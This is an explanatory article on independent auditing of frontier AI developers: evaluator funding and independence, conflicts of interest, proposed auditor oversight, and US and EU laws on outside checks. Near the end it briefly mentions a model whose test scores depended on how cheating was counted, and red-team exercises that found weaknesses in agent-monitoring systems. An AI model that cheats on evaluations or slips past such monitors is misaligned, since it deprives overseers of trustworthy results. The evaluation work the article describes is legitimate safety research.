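The Gujarat trial showed how badly outside inspection can fail when the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. METR avoids the payment part of that problem. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR relies mainly on donations, and it cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It lists charitable foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters.

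METR can afford this policy because its fundraising has gone well. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is a lot for an evaluation nonprofit, but Anthropic took in as much in about 14 hours at its second-quarter rate. Donor funding could also bias results towards alarm, because people who give money to study catastrophic AI risk may prefer to support evaluators who find some.

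Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. METR does not need their money but cannot do much of this work without their permission. A developer that disliked a report could choose not to invite METR back, as Wijk and colleagues worried after the Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic says that an outside evaluator needs expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that independence means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's plans for another evaluator fit poorly with this definition. It is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at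 least $1 billion to a joint effort to develop safeguards. Accenture therefore has much more to lose from a falling-out than a nonprofit that takes no fees, though this does not prove that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic.

OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a possible buyer is still an unusual client for an independent assessor.

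Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry in either direction. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Under such contracts, OpenAI could not easily have given its four assessors different rights to speak to staff. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. A central fund, like the one in Gujarat, is an obvious candidate. It would help more if someone other than the developer also assigned the auditor.

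The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and can punish the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. An AI version would need the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain business from compulsory audits but would also have to submit to the new inspections.

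Evaluators have begun to write their own standards, though developers can ignore them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

### What the law requires

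Apollo's work at OpenAI will end after four months, and only reputation and their own promises oblige developers to invite evaluators back. Laws could require them to, but by December 2026 legislators had mostly required developers to publish information and report incidents, and had left testing to the developers themselves.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
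| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and say how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any |
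| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois audit duty | Begins in 2028 | Developers that the law covers must have an audit |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; six companies signed in September 2026 | Signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls |
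| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft legislation | Proposals | None unless legislators pass them |

The European Union has the strongest power to check a developer's work. If a company's documents do not show whether it is following the rules, the European Commission can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $1.3 billion. But the Commission does not have to evaluate each model before release, and it needs enough specialists to use its power well.

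A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Companies that sign it normally agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means in practice, so a company could give evaluators far less access than METR has at Anthropic and still claim to comply.

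California's law penalizes large developers for breaking their word. A large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can enforce these duties, but they do not help him find out whether a company ran its evaluations properly, because the company still supplies most of the information.

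In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed the next year, does not require independent audits.

New York's law also relies mostly on publication and incident reports. Reporting deadlines can help even without audits, because some victims would not otherwise learn of an intrusion. But a 72-hour deadline normally cannot help while the developer does not know what its agents have done.

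Illinois's audit requirement is the most direct legal challenge to self-assessment in the United States, but developers there can still grade their own work until it takes effect in 2028. The delay gives evaluators and officials time to agree on what auditors should check. If they do not agree, companies may comply by hiring the least demanding auditor.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it may have had some effect, since OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention the pledge Altman had made two weeks before the Accord. A company that signs a loosely worded joint promise can more easily drop a stronger promise it made alone.

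The proposals are harder to assess because legislators often change bills substantially before passing them. Anthropic's draft deserves particular scrutiny because a company that has already given METR access loses little from a law that makes its competitors do the same, and would gain from one that required only what it already does. Basing the law on existing practice may make it more practical, but the company's interest is a reason to compare the draft with what evaluators asked for, such as private interviews and fewer redactions.

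### The case against compulsory audits

The tests may not be ready for use in law. METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol that a result can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. If a law required models to pass such a test, the choice of scoring rule would matter more than the model's behaviour. This is a strong argument against writing a particular score into law but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can still confirm that a company tested the final model and reported all the results, even if nobody agrees on which score is dangerous.

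A law that lists what an auditor must check also risks box-ticking, because companies learn to satisfy the list and auditors have little reason to look further. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want auditors to choose their own methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. But a court can enforce a checklist more easily than an auditor's discretion. The best compromise may be for the law to set out the auditor's rights, including access and publication, and leave most of the tests to people who can update them.

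Another objection is capture, in which inspectors come to serve the industry they inspect. Critics of the Anthropic arrangement compare it to conflicts of interest in accounting, and some conclude that only governments can do the job. Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a government agency with legal powers, while METR has access only because Anthropic allows it.

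A government agency would not necessarily do better. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on Boeing, and an AI agency would have to compete with the companies for staff. But a government can guarantee inspectors access, which a nonprofit cannot do for itself. It could also assign private evaluators to companies, so it would not need to employ every evaluator itself.

Developers have a more serious objection about secrecy, because every evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another person whom spies or thieves can target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic reduces the risk by having the METR team work on company hardware, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

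METR also works with OpenAI, and evaluators who have studied both companies could tell each of them which faults to look for. If that separation keeps evaluators from sharing what they learn, the public loses some of this benefit. Anthropic also withholds details of its model architecture because evaluators may work with competitors, though it says it generally tries to share them when they matter enough. A law could require evaluators to keep information confidential and punish leaks, but some risk of leaks would remain.

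Even a team of 20 auditors, at an illustrative $1 million each, would cost less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate. As with testing, delay would be a bigger burden than the fee if the law made a company wait for the auditor before a launch. The fee could be an obstacle for a small developer, which is why SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

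Useful outside checks can be quick. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring systems, also in three weeks. Neither exercise had to delay a launch, because the companies were already using the systems being tested, but both depended on the company inviting the evaluators.
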